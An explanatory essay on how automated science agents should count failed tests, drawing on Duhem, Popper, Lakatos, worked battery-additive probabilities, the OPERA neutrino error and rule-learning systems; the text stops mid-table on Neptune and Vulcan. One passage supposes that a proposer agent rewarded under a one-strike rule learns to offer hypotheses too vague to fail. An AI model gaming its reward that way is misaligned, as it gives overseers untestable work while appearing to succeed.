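# One-strike refutation or tolerance of anomalies: how automated science should count failed tests

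## What a failed test can and cannot show

Automated science uses AI systems to carry out scientific research, from forming a hypothesis to testing it and deciding what to try next. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) identifies Adam, a robot scientist for yeast genetics, as the first AI scientist. Adam chose experiments that would distinguish between competing hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robotics, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Newer systems use large language models for much of this work. Every system needs a rule for how to treat a hypothesis that fails a test. If the rule is too harsh, the system discards true hypotheses because of bad tests, and if it is too lenient, the system keeps false ones. Philosophers of science have argued over the right rule for more than a century, and engineers now have to write one into software.

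A *discovery agent* is an AI system that proposes hypotheses, has them tested and decides what to do next. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) formalizes this process. A hypothesis is a rule that predicts an outcome for any experiment, and a hidden mechanism produces the real outcomes. The agent can run only a fixed number of experiments. At each step, it either runs one or proposes (or revises) a hypothesis. At the end it submits one hypothesis, which should match the hidden mechanism as closely as possible. The agent never observes the mechanism directly, so it can judge its hypotheses only by its experimental results.

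The two most important roles in such a system are the *proposer*, which puts forward hypotheses, and the *test designer*, which devises tests for them. One model can play both roles, but many developers separate them. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes ExperiGen, in which a Generator proposes hypotheses about a dataset and an Experimenter evaluates them statistically. *FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for searching the web, in which a Searcher proposes candidate answers and independent Falsifiers look for evidence against them.

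Dou and colleagues also trained their system by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores an agent's actions and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Part of the score rewards falsifying an unsupported hypothesis. In the simplest scheme of this kind, the agent that proposes a hypothesis is rewarded while it keeps passing tests, and the agent that designs the tests is rewarded when a hypothesis fails one. The rule for interpreting a failed test therefore also determines which behaviour training reinforces.

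### The logic of refutation

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) opens its argument with a passage from 1964 in which the physicist Richard Feynman said, "If it disagrees with experiment, it is wrong." The remark relies on an old inference that logicians call *modus tollens*. Let H be a hypothesis and O an observation that it predicts.

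1. If H is true, O occurs.
2. O does not occur.
3. Therefore H is false.

The inference is valid, so anyone who accepts the first two lines must accept the third. Observing O does not prove H, because O can occur for reasons that have nothing to do with H. A single failed test thus seems able to refute H, while no number of successful tests can prove it. Karl Popper built his philosophy of science on this asymmetry.

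The weak point is line 1. The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, compared experimental refutation with the mathematician's reduction to absurdity, where a proposition falls because a contradiction follows from it, and then argued that the likeness is misleading. A hypothesis on its own hardly ever predicts a reading on an instrument. The prediction follows only from the hypothesis together with *auxiliary assumptions*, which are all the other things that must hold for the prediction to follow, such as a working instrument or correct code. Writing them as A₁ to Aₙ gives a different argument:

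1. If H and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ are all true, O occurs.
2. O does not occur.
3. Therefore at least one of H, A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ is false.

This argument is as valid as the first, but its conclusion is much weaker. Something in the bundle is false, and the result alone does not show which part.

Duhem's own example comes from optics. F. E. Neumann held that in polarised light the vibration runs parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener deduced that two crossing beams should then produce a pattern of light and dark bands. He set up the beams, found no such bands, and declared Neumann wrong. But Wiener's deduction also assumed that brightness depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré pointed out that if brightness depends on potential energy instead, Neumann's hypothesis is compatible with Wiener's result. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has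 to infer the seat of an illness from symptoms of the whole body, rather than a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and inspect each wheel.

Duhem confined the thesis to physics. But he acknowledged that a chemist or physiologist who reads a thermometer or a galvanometer is trusting the physics behind it, so the thesis also applies to most modern laboratories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, later philosophers have tended to extend it to every field of inquiry.

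A failed test does not show which assumption is wrong, but it does not follow that every hypothesis can be saved by changing a different assumption. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues against a common reading on which Duhem showed that it always can. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory, questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune. They tried the same approach when Mercury strayed, proposing a planet called Vulcan, but no such planet existed. Mercury's orbit was not explained until Einstein's theory of gravitation.

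Duhem also said that an experimenter who blames the hypothesis for a failed test is trusting everything else the test relied on, so the refutation is only as strong as that trust. This makes refutation a matter of degree rather than of logic. The experimenter can examine the other assumptions by checking the instrument, rerunning the code, and repeating the test elsewhere.

### Two error rates and a battery additive

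Two probabilities describe how much a test deserves that confidence. The *false-refutation rate* is the probability that a true hypothesis fails the test, and the *detection rate* is the probability that a false hypothesis fails it. A perfect test would have a false-refutation rate of 0% and a detection rate of 100%, and Feynman's sentence would then be true without qualification.

Suppose a proposer puts forward the hypothesis that a certain additive makes battery cells last longer. The additive goes in small amounts into the electrolyte, the liquid that carries charge between a cell's two electrodes. A test designer has one batch of cells made with the additive and one without. A cycler, a machine that charges and discharges cells over and over and logs their voltage and current, runs both batches for a few hundred cycles. The prediction is that the treated cells will keep more of their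 original capacity, by a margin fixed beforehand. Other tests can vary the temperature, the voltage or the speed of charging. Let every test have a false-refutation rate of 10% and a detection rate of 60%:

| | Fails the test | Passes the test |
|---|---|---|
| The additive works | 10% | 90% |
| The additive does not work | 60% | 40% |

These figures are assumed for illustration, but they are not unusual. A useless additive can pass because the treated batch happened to contain the better cells, or because the test designer set the passing threshold too low.

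Both numbers differ from the significance level, which limits how often a test reports an effect where none exists. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, an automated tester that uses such a limit to control how often it endorses a false hypothesis. The significance level does not limit how often a true hypothesis fails. A laboratory that tests too few cells can hold its significance level at 5% and still fail most of the additives that work.

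A failed test here means one that runs to completion and produces a result that contradicts the hypothesis's prediction. If POPPER cannot complete an experiment or finds too little data, it logs a failed attempt and moves on without counting it against the hypothesis. *StatefulDiscovery* (2026) likewise treats "inconclusive" as a separate outcome from "weaken" and "refute".

### How a working additive can fail

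Most literally, a test can fail because the cycler is faulty. *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (Pang, Adhikari and colleagues, 2025) reports abnormal readings in a widely used public dataset of 124 commercial cells. In one cycle, the discharge voltage of a cell with an operating limit of 3.6 volts reached 4.5. The paper lists equipment breakdown and sensor errors among the usual causes of such irregularities, along with defects in the cells themselves. Less obvious faults are hard to catch. In one cell with four irregular cycles, each of the simple statistical detectors tested missed at least one. A test designer who sees only a final capacity figure has little chance of noticing such faults.

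Faulty code can also produce a clean-looking negative result, for example if a script swaps the labels of the two batches or measures capacity loss from the wrong starting cycle. In *One Reflection Is Not Enough*, Ma, Chu and colleagues (2026) describe this form of Duhem's problem in AI agents that run computational experiments. They observe that the same flat curve or useless metric can come from a weak hypothesis, an experimental design that does not fit the question, or a defect in the implementation, and that each needs a different fix. Some systems include checks, as in *AutoDiscovery* (2025), where one agent has up to six attempts to get the code for an experiment right, and a separate reviewer then judges whether what ran matches the plan and can support a verdict on the hypothesis.

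A test can also go wrong because it uses too few cells, even if every machine and every line of code works. Cells from the same production batch age at different rates. Dechent, Greenbank and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of Li-ion degradation test sample sizes*, fitted ageing models to five datasets and found that a stable estimate of this spread took 9 to 13 cells per test condition, depending on the model. Most ageing studies, they note, use about one to three. Frenander and Thiringer (2024), in *Analysis of the number of replicates required for Li-ion battery degradation testing*, put the minimum at four for the commercial cells they tested. Both papers estimate how many cells are needed to measure the spread. The number needed to detect an additive's benefit depends on how large the benefit is. If it is modest and the test compares two treated cells with two untreated ones, one poor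 treated cell can hide it. Statisticians call a test *underpowered* when it is too small or too noisy to show a real effect.

Finally, the test may check something the hypothesis never implied. For example, in *Closed-loop discovery of fluorinated electrolyte additives for high-voltage lithium-metal batteries*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five language models screen a library of more than 20,000 molecules, from which human experts picked nine for the laboratory. The team measured each additive in four ways. One molecule, F062, did not improve Coulombic efficiency, a measure of how much lithium a cell recovers in each cycle, yet full cells containing it cycled stably at the higher doses. Another, P034, improved the efficiency, but full cells containing it faded. If the team had measured only efficiency, F062 would have failed and P034 would have passed, and both results would have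 been wrong about how long a cell lasts.

What a failed test can show also depends on the dose. At a concentration of 1% by weight, cells with F062 lost almost all their capacity within 80 cycles. This result counts against the claim that F062 makes cells last longer at that dose. Whether it counts against the original hypothesis depends on what the proposer meant. If the hypothesis names no dose, the proposer and the test designer can disagree about that after the test.

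In a similar case from biology, Huang and colleagues use POPPER to test the hypothesis that a gene, ZAP70, regulates production of the immune signal interleukin-2. POPPER first checked for physical contact between the gene's protein and the proteins of the interleukin-2 pathway, and found no evidence of any. But a gene can regulate a process through intermediaries, without such contact. Later tests, on gene activity across tissues and on rare genetic variants, strongly supported the hypothesis.

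### Four things "rejecting" can mean

When a hypothesis fails a test, people say that the scientist or the system "rejects" it. This can mean four different things: believing the hypothesis is false, stopping work on it, no longer rewarding it, or deleting it from the record. A rule for failed tests has to specify which of these it triggers.

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes a protocol that separately stores, for each hypothesis, the probability the agent gives it, a working status, and a log that the agent can add to but not erase. The agent may mark a hypothesis "refuted" only once its probability has dropped to 0.2 or below. In one run, a hypothesis entered at 0.35, fell to 0.16 on new evidence, and was marked refuted, with its whole history still in the log. The agent shelved another as "dormant" while its probability was near the middle of the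 scale, because a refined version had replaced it. Work on it stopped although nobody had concluded that it was false. It can also be reasonable to keep testing a hypothesis that is probably false. For example, a laboratory that thinks an additive is probably useless may run one more test if the test is cheap and a working additive would be valuable.

The reward for testing a hypothesis can also differ from the agent's belief in it. *AutoDiscovery* guides its search by Bayesian surprise, which is roughly how much a result shifts belief, so a result that sharply lowers belief in a confidently held hypothesis can score well. A reward scheme could also stop rewarding work on a hypothesis that the agent still believes and tests.

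Deleting a failed hypothesis is the hardest option to defend. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an AI system, directed by scientists, whose preserved negative results narrowed the search and informed later hypotheses. Dou and colleagues remove rejected candidates from their agent's working state but keep the evidence against them. Keeping the hypothesis and its data also lets a laboratory correct a mistaken rejection, for example if the cycler turns out to have been faulty.

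### Three positions

The *one-strike rule* drops a hypothesis, and ends its reward, at the first failed test. Tolerance, an idea from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, treats a failure as an *anomaly*, a result that conflicts with a theory but doesn't end work on it. It allows anomalies as long as the line of research keeps making new predictions that succeed. Weighing counts every result for or against the hypothesis in proportion to the result's strength, using Bayesian updating or a related method, and stops when the total crosses a threshold.

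Much of the disagreement is about how often a test fails because of a flaw in the test rather than in the hypothesis, and how well anyone can know that rate for a new kind of experiment. Tolerance is also difficult because someone has to judge whether a line of research is productive or stagnant while the work is still going on, and a proposer who wants to blame the equipment is rarely neutral. AI systems raise two more questions: what discovery agents now do when a test fails, and what a proposer and a test designer will learn to do once their reward depends on how failed tests are counted.

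## One-strike refutation: ending a hypothesis at its first failed test

Written as a procedure for a discovery agent, the one-strike rule is short:

1. The proposer puts forward a hypothesis and starts to earn reward for it.
2. The test designer devises a test and states in advance which result will count as a failure.
3. If the hypothesis fails, work on it stops, its reward ends, and the proposer goes back to step 1.
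4. If it passes, the test designer goes back to step 2, until the budget for testing this hypothesis runs out.

The procedure has no step for finding out why a test failed. If the proposer revises a hypothesis after a failure, the revised version counts as a new hypothesis and gets no credit for tests the old one passed. The failed hypothesis can stay in the agent's log, but the procedure never brings it back.

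### The case for strictness

The rule's philosophical support comes from Karl Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in German in 1934 and in English in 1959. In its first chapter, *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, Popper illustrates the asymmetry between proof and refutation with the claim that all swans are white, which a single black swan contradicts. He wanted scientists to expose competing theories to "the fiercest struggle for survival" and keep the fittest.

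Popper conceded that a determined defender can always escape refutation. The fourth chapter, *Falsifiability*, lists four ways to do so: add an assumption that explains the failure away, change a definition, doubt the experimenter, or doubt the theorist who derived the prediction. None of these breaks a rule of logic, so Popper proposed that scientists decide never to save a theory by such means. He still allowed a new auxiliary assumption if it made the theory easier to refute. Suppose the battery additive fails its first test, and the proposer answers that it works only in some cells, without saying which. Popper would not accept this answer, because it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. If the proposer instead answers that water got into the treated batch, a chemist can test that answer by checking the leftover electrolyte.

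Good rescues can be hard to tell from bad ones. Popper's example of a bad one was the hypothesis of George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz that moving bodies shrink slightly in their direction of travel. It explained why Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had not detected the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists then believed carried light. Popper wrote that the hypothesis had no testable consequences, but in a later note he called this a mistake, which the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum had pointed out. A program that has to judge a proposer's rescues will make such mistakes too. The one-strike rule avoids them by allowing no rescues.

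*Strong Inference* (Platt, 1964) added an argument from speed. Platt, a biophysicist, asked why molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing so much faster than other fields, and thought the main reason was their method. Scientists in those fields listed several alternative hypotheses, devised an experiment that would exclude at least one of them whatever the result, ran it to get a clean result, and started again with the hypotheses that remained. For example, after James Watson and Francis Crick proposed that DNA is a double helix, biologists asked whether its two strands stay together or separate when a cell divides. Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl showed that they separate, which excluded the alternative. If each experiment excludes half of the remaining hypotheses, ten experiments are enough to reduce 1,000 candidates to one.

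Platt also recommended working on several hypotheses at once because scientists with only one grow attached to it. Critics have objected that he idealised the fields he used as models. But *Fifty years of J. R. Platt's strong inference* describes Platt's paper as inspiring to new scientists because it presents great science as a skill that people can learn. A method that can be taught in explicit steps is also a good candidate for software to carry out.

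Strong inference is less strict than the one-strike rule because it treats experimenter error as one of the possibilities to exclude. Platt describes the blackboards of Crick and Sidney Brenner at their laboratory in Cambridge, which had a surprising new result on the top line. Below it were either two or three possible explanations or a list headed "What he did wrong", followed by experiments and controls to narrow down the possibilities.

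The newest argument for strictness is that AI systems can produce a large volume of claims. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same data from an American health survey and opposite goals. Agent A had to show that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and Agent B had to show that there is no such link. Both had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend, and both succeeded. Agent A found that symptom scores, on a scale from 0 to 27, were 0.045 points lower for every extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no link, was 0.0006. Agent B found no evidence of a link (p = 0.855).

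Fa and Culjak propose a *falsification-first standard* for claims that agents help to produce from existing data. Each claim should come with evidence that an agent has tried to disprove it by suggesting other explanations and running checks that would expose an error. Scientists often skipped such checks because they took time, but an agent can run them with almost no effort. The standard requires severe tests, but it doesn't require rejecting a claim at its first failure. Fa and Culjak also want independent replication, and cite the statistician Ronald Fisher's view that no isolated experiment is enough to demonstrate a natural phenomenon.

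Their own experiment shows how a one-strike rule could end a hypothesis over an inconclusive test. Agent B reported its result per nanomole. In Agent A's units, its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to +0.06, which includes Agent A's estimate of −0.045, so Agent B's analysis was too imprecise to rule out the effect Agent A found. But if the test designer had named "a statistically significant link" as the prediction, the hypothesis would have failed Agent B's test, and the one-strike rule would have ended it.

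### What Popper required

Popper did not hold the one-strike rule. He comes close to it in one sentence of his first chapter, where he writes that a theory is false if the conclusions drawn from it turn out to be false. In *Falsifiability*, though, he distinguishes between whether a theory could conflict with an observation and when scientists should treat it as refuted. He argues that a single contrary observation is not enough to refute a theory, and that scientists should consider it falsified only when they have found a reproducible effect that contradicts it. They must state that effect as a hypothesis, which Popper calls a *falsifying hypothesis*, and it must pass tests of its own.

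For the battery additive, one bad result from one treated batch would not meet this standard. The laboratory would have to propose a hypothesis such as "cells with this additive lose capacity at least as fast as cells without it" and then confirm it on new cells.

The biologist J. H. Woodger asked Popper how often an effect has to recur before it counts as reproducible. Popper answered that in some cases it need not recur even once. If someone reports a family of white ravens at the New York zoo, the report contradicts the claim that all ravens are black. Even if the birds have died by the time a doubter arrives, the doubter can still question witnesses and read documents. On this view, reproducibility means that other people can check the report, and the number of repetitions matters less. Popper applied the same standard to defenders of a theory. They may not dismiss a checkable experiment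 by calling the experimenter incompetent, but must instead produce a counter-experiment.

Philosophers call the view that one contrary result refutes a theory *naive falsificationism*. Lakatos made the term well known in his criticism of Popper, and many people still think Popper held this view. Popper complained that people constantly misread him this way, since his book says that nobody can conclusively disprove a theory. The one-strike rule turns naive falsificationism into a procedure and attaches a reward to it.

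### The neutrinos that arrived early

In September 2011, physicists announced a result that seemed to contradict Einstein's theory of relativity. OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, was recording neutrinos, nearly massless particles, sent from the CERN laboratory 730 kilometres away. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova et al., 2011) reported that the neutrinos arrived about 61 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The result was based on more than 15,000 neutrinos, and the gap was six times the combined uncertainty of the measurement, so chance was a very unlikely explanation. The one-strike rule would have required physicists to reject relativity because of this result.

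The OPERA team instead asked other physicists to look for a mistake. CERN's press release *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, updated until June 2012, records that the team repeated the measurement in November 2011 with very short pulses, so that it could match each neutrino to the pulse that had produced it. About 20 neutrinos arrived, and they were early too. This ruled out one possible source of error, but the repeat still relied on the same timing equipment at Gran Sasso.

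Adam and colleagues explain in the corrected version of their paper that the fault was in that equipment. An optical fibre carrying the time signal to the detector's main clock was not properly connected, which delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds. They also found that an oscillator in the clock ran slightly fast, which had the opposite effect. To find out when the fibre problem began, physicists compared the times that OPERA and LVD, a detector about 160 metres away, had recorded for cosmic-ray particles passing through both. The two sets of times shifted apart in August 2008 and stayed apart until December 2011, so the fault affected all the data behind the claim. After the corrections, the neutrinos were 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds, which is consistent with the speed of light.

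In March 2012, a neighbouring experiment called ICARUS reported timing seven neutrinos, all travelling at speeds consistent with that of light. Although there were only seven, they were strong evidence against the original result because ICARUS had its own timing system. By June, four experiments at Gran Sasso agreed with one another.

The case supports Popper's demand for a reproducible effect, but also shows that the demand should be stricter. OPERA reproduced its effect once, in November, with the same fibre still loose. Repeating a test protects a hypothesis only against errors that can differ between the two runs. For a battery laboratory, this means repeating the test with another cycler, newly made cells and, ideally, analysis code written by someone else.

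### How many true hypotheses survive

The effect of the one-strike rule depends on two rates from the battery example, the false-refutation rate f (10%) and the detection rate d (60%). If tests err independently, a true hypothesis survives n tests with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, and a false one with probability (1 − d)ⁿ.

| Number of tests | A working additive survives them all | A useless additive survives them all |
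|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% |
| 3 | 73% | 6% |
| 5 | 59% | 1% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 12% | almost 0% |

After seven tests, the rule is more likely to have discarded a working additive than to have kept it. If testing never stops, every hypothesis eventually fails, because even a true hypothesis's chance of passing n tests, (1 − f)ⁿ, shrinks towards zero for any false-refutation rate f above zero.

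Now suppose a proposer suggests 1,000 additives, of which 100 work. Three tests leave about 73 working additives and 58 useless ones, so more than half of the survivors work, compared with a tenth of the original list. Because most useless additives drop out at the first or second test, the laboratory runs about 1,675 tests instead of the 3,000 needed to test every additive three times. This is the rule at its best, and these advantages matter when a machine can produce thousands of candidates.

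Ten tests leave about 35 working additives and probably no useless ones. The laboratory can be almost certain that the remaining additives work, but it has rejected about 65 others that also work. Strong inference can lose true hypotheses in the same way. If each result has a 10% chance of excluding the true hypothesis, that hypothesis has only a 35% chance of surviving ten experiments.

Suppose, following Popper's condition, that a failure counts only if an independent repeat of the test also fails. The false-refutation rate falls to 10% of 10%, or 1%, and the detection rate falls to 60% of 60%, or 36%. After ten such tests, about 90 of the 100 working additives survive instead of 35, but so do about 10 of the 900 useless ones. For most laboratories this would be a good trade, because they can test the few remaining useless additives further, whereas nobody looks again at additives the rule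 has discarded.

These figures assume that errors are independent. If the repeat uses the same faulty cycler, it will probably fail for the same reason, and the false-refutation rate will stay close to 10%.

### When the rule works well

The one-strike rule suits fields where a true hypothesis almost never fails a test. With a false-refutation rate of 0.1% per test, a true hypothesis survives ten tests 99% of the time and a hundred tests 90% of the time. In mathematics the rate can be practically zero. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. That one failure is enough to refute the hypothesis that the formula always gives primes.

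Bisht and colleagues draw a similar contrast between mathematics and materials science. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, either verifies a result or returns a detailed error within seconds. In materials science, a computer calculation can take hours and gives only an indirect measure of whether a material is stable. Making the material can take months, and scientists still have to interpret the result before it counts as evidence.

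The false-refutation rate is also hard to know when agents design their own tests. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, finds that agents routinely compute p-values but have no comparable method for deciding whether a test is appropriate or large enough. An agent may also change a method, a dataset and a setting at once, so nobody can tell which one produced the result. A developer who cannot estimate how often such tests reject true hypotheses has no basis for choosing one-strike refutation, which depends on this almost never happening.

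The rule also requires that discarded hypotheses be easy to replace. A laboratory that wants any working additive, rather than a particular one, can tolerate rejecting some that work. If one in ten proposals works and each gets up to three tests, the laboratory needs about 14 proposals and 23 tests for each working additive that passes. If its tests never failed a working additive, it would need 10 proposals and 17 tests. When a language model can supply the four extra proposals for almost no money, wrongly rejecting working additives adds only about six tests.

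The calculation is very different when only one hypothesis is right. Suppose a manufacturer wants to know why its cells swell, and one of the proposed explanations is correct. Over three tests, the rule has a 27% chance of discarding that explanation. If it does, the agent will spend the rest of its budget on the hundreds of others the proposer can offer, all of them wrong. Popper noted that scientists usually have a replacement ready before they falsify a hypothesis, because the decisive experiment is normally a test between two rivals. The one-strike rule does not require a replacement to be ready. It also gives a proposer a reason to offer hypotheses too vague to fail, even when tests are good and replacements are easy to generate.

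### Elimination in machine learning

AI researchers were using elimination long before language models. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes DENDRAL, which Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and Carl Djerassi developed in 1965. DENDRAL worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of the fragments a molecule breaks into. It generated candidate structures, compared them with the spectrum, and eliminated those that did not fit. Elimination suits this problem because a given set of atoms can join in only a limited number of ways, and a computer can generate each candidate with little computation. But if the program's rules about how molecules break apart are wrong, it can eliminate the correct structure.

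In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell generalized elimination with the *version space*, the set of all rules a program can express that agree with every example so far. Each new example removes the rules that misclassify it, and when one rule is left, the program has its answer. Suppose a program is learning which additives work from a list of tested molecules. If the list wrongly labels one working molecule as useless, the program discards the correct rule, however well it fits everything else. The program may then settle on a wrong rule or find that no rule is left.

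*Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) presents a more recent system, Popper (unrelated to the language-model tester POPPER), which goes further and eliminates rules it has never tested. Popper learns logic programs, which are sets of if-then rules, from positive examples that a program should cover and negative examples that it should not. It generates a program and tests it on the examples. The program fails if it misses any positive example or covers any negative one, and Popper uses the failure to narrow its search.

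Suppose Popper is learning what a grandparent is, and is given the facts that Ann is Cal's grandmother and Bob's mother. It first tries the rule "X is a grandparent of Y if X is older than Y". This wrongly makes Ann a grandparent of Bob, and any broader rule would make the same mistake, so Popper can drop all the broader rules. Next it tries "X is a grandparent of Y if X is the father of Y's father", which fails to identify Ann as Cal's grandmother. Adding conditions cannot make a rule cover more people, so Popper can drop all the narrower versions too. In experiments on toy games, robot strategies and list-processing tasks, Cropper and Morel found that this pruning drastically improved learning.

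These deductions are safe only if the examples are correct, because a single bad label can remove the right program along with a whole family of similar ones. Even if only 1% of labels are wrong, the chance that 100 examples are all correct is 37%, and for 500 examples it is less than 1%. In any larger collection of real data, the right program will therefore almost certainly fail at least one example, and a system that requires a perfect record will reject it.

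Designers therefore made later systems more tolerant. One approach keeps every rule that misclassifies no more than a set number of examples. Another, used by descendants of Popper, scores each program by adding its length to the number of examples it gets wrong, and looks for the lowest total. A 6-symbol rule that misclassifies 2 examples scores 8, so it beats a 20-symbol rule that fits every example by listing exceptions. The search becomes harder, because one mistake no longer justifies dropping every broader or narrower version of a rule. The system can discard a group of programs only when it can show that none of them would score lower than the best one it has found.

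## Tolerating anomalies: Lakatos's research programmes

Learning programs built for noisy data keep a rule that makes a few mistakes if it is short and mostly right. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics, proposed different grounds for keeping scientific theories that fail some tests. His essay *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970) appeared in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, a volume he edited with Alan Musgrave. He argued that major theories conflict with some known results from the start, and that scientists are often right to carry on anyway, as long as the work keeps leading them to unexpected facts.

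### Three versions of falsificationism

Lakatos began by distinguishing three versions of the view that science advances by refuting theories. *Dogmatic falsificationism* treats observations as certain, so one contrary observation disproves a theory. Lakatos objected that observations depend on theories. Galileo's report of mountains on the Moon, for example, was only as reliable as the optics of his telescope, which his contemporaries doubted. Lakatos also objected that many of the best theories rule out no observation on their own.

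He illustrated the second objection with an invented story. A small planet strays from the path that Newton's theory predicts. A physicist suggests that an unknown planet is pulling on it, and astronomers build a bigger telescope to look for the unknown planet. They find nothing, so the physicist suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding it. A satellite finds no cloud, so the physicist suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Finding any of these suggested causes would count as a triumph for Newton's theory, but failing to find one leads only to another suggestion. Newton's laws rule out the planet's actual path only if nothing else is affecting it, and no observation can establish that.

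*Naive methodological falsificationists* accept that observations are fallible, but agree to treat some of them as settled for a test, usually after repeating the experiment. They also decide when they have done enough to rule out outside influences. If the theory still fails, they reject it for good, knowing that it might be true. The one-strike rule is harsher because it omits these checks.

Lakatos thought that even this version fits the history of science badly. Theorists have often successfully challenged experimental results. Newton, for instance, told the Astronomer Royal, John Flamsteed, that some of his data on the Moon needed correcting, and taught him a better theory of how the atmosphere bends light. Flamsteed revised his figures accordingly.

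Lakatos's own view, *sophisticated falsificationism*, compares a theory with its rivals. A theory T is falsified only when someone has proposed another theory, T′, that meets three conditions:

1. T′ predicts facts that T makes improbable or rules out.
2. T′ explains everything that T successfully explained.
3. Some of the new predictions of T′ have succeeded.

Lakatos wrote that "there is no falsification before the emergence of a better theory." Until then, a contrary result is an anomaly. Scientists can try replacing any of the assumptions behind the failed prediction, and they learn which one was at fault when a replacement leads to new discoveries.

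### Hard core and protective belt

The sophisticated version judges a series of theories instead of a single one. Lakatos called such a series a *research programme* when its members share a *hard core*, a set of claims that the programme's scientists have decided not to give up. When a test fails, they change the *protective belt* of auxiliary assumptions around the core. The hard core of Newton's programme was his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. Its protective belt included the theories behind the astronomers' instruments and assumptions about the number and masses of the planets.

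Each programme has two sets of rules. Under the *negative heuristic*, scientists do not blame the hard core for a failed test. The *positive heuristic* is a rough plan for developing the protective belt, and scientists can often use it to choose their next problem before any test has failed. Newton started with a single planet, treated as a point, moving around a fixed sun. This contradicted his third law, which requires the planet to pull on the sun too, so he let both move around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, gave them size and spin, and allowed for the pull between them.

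Newton knew that his first models were false, so a failed test of one of them would have taught him little. Lakatos considered it "dangerous methodological cruelty" to hold the early versions of a programme to strict tests. Likewise, if a discovery agent starts with a simplified battery model that leaves out temperature, a mismatch on a hot day is expected and would teach the agent little.

Lakatos allowed scientists to protect a programme's hard core while the programme was producing new knowledge, but he thought they might have to abandon the core once the programme stopped doing so.

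### Progress, degeneration and ad hoc changes

To tell a productive programme from a stagnant one, Lakatos considered a series of theories T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. Each comes from changing an auxiliary assumption of the one before to deal with an anomaly, and each keeps its predecessor's successes. He then defined:

- **Theoretical progress:** each new theory predicts some fact that its predecessor did not, and that scientists had no reason to expect.
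- **Empirical progress:** some of these new predictions also succeed.
- **Degeneration:** the series lacks either kind of progress.

A *progressive* programme needs both kinds of progress. Every change must predict something new, but these predictions need to succeed only "every now and then". Scientists can therefore check the first requirement as soon as someone proposes a change, but may wait decades to check the second.

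According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), one of Lakatos's favourite examples of success was Edmond Halley's use of Newtonian mechanics to calculate a comet's orbit and predict its return. The comet came back as Halley had said. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism. It predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialized society, and after the revolution came in Russia instead, Marxists added an explanation.

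An *ad hoc change* removes an anomaly without making any new prediction that succeeds. Some such changes predict nothing new, like the claim that a battery additive works only in some unspecified cells. Others make new predictions that all fail. Lakatos's example is the theory of radiation that Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed in 1924.

Lakatos also called a change "ad hoc" if it had nothing to do with the programme's plan, even if it made a new prediction that succeeded. Without this rule, a scientist could rescue any theory by attaching an unrelated claim that happened to be true. Suppose an additive fails its test, and the proposer adds that cells from a certain factory are unusually heavy. Even if this is new and correct, it doesn't support the claim about the additive. Lakatos's historical example is the formula for the radiation of hot bodies that Max Planck published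 in 1900. Planck found it by fitting a curve to measurements, and only afterwards worked out a theory to support it.

### Neptune and Vulcan

The discovery of Neptune and the failed search for Vulcan are a fair test of these definitions, because astronomers responded to both anomalies in almost the same way.

In the 1840s, Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to pull Uranus off its predicted path. In September 1846, Johann Galle pointed the Berlin observatory's telescope at the position Le Verrier had calculated and found Neptune that night, less than one degree away.

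In 1859, Le Verrier reported that the pull of the known planets did not fully explain Mercury's orbit. The point of the orbit nearest the Sun moves slowly forward, and he calculated that 38 arcseconds of this movement per century were unexplained (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Later calculations gave 43. Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. Edmond Lescarbault, a French country doctor, reported having seen a dark spot cross the Sun, and the supposed planet was named Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, including during solar eclipses, but never confirmed a sighting.

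| | Uranus | Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| Protected claim | Newton's laws | Newton's laws |
| Changed assumption | There are no other large planets | There is no other matter near the Sun |
| New prediction | A planet beyond Uranus | A planet or smaller bodies inside Mercury's orbit |
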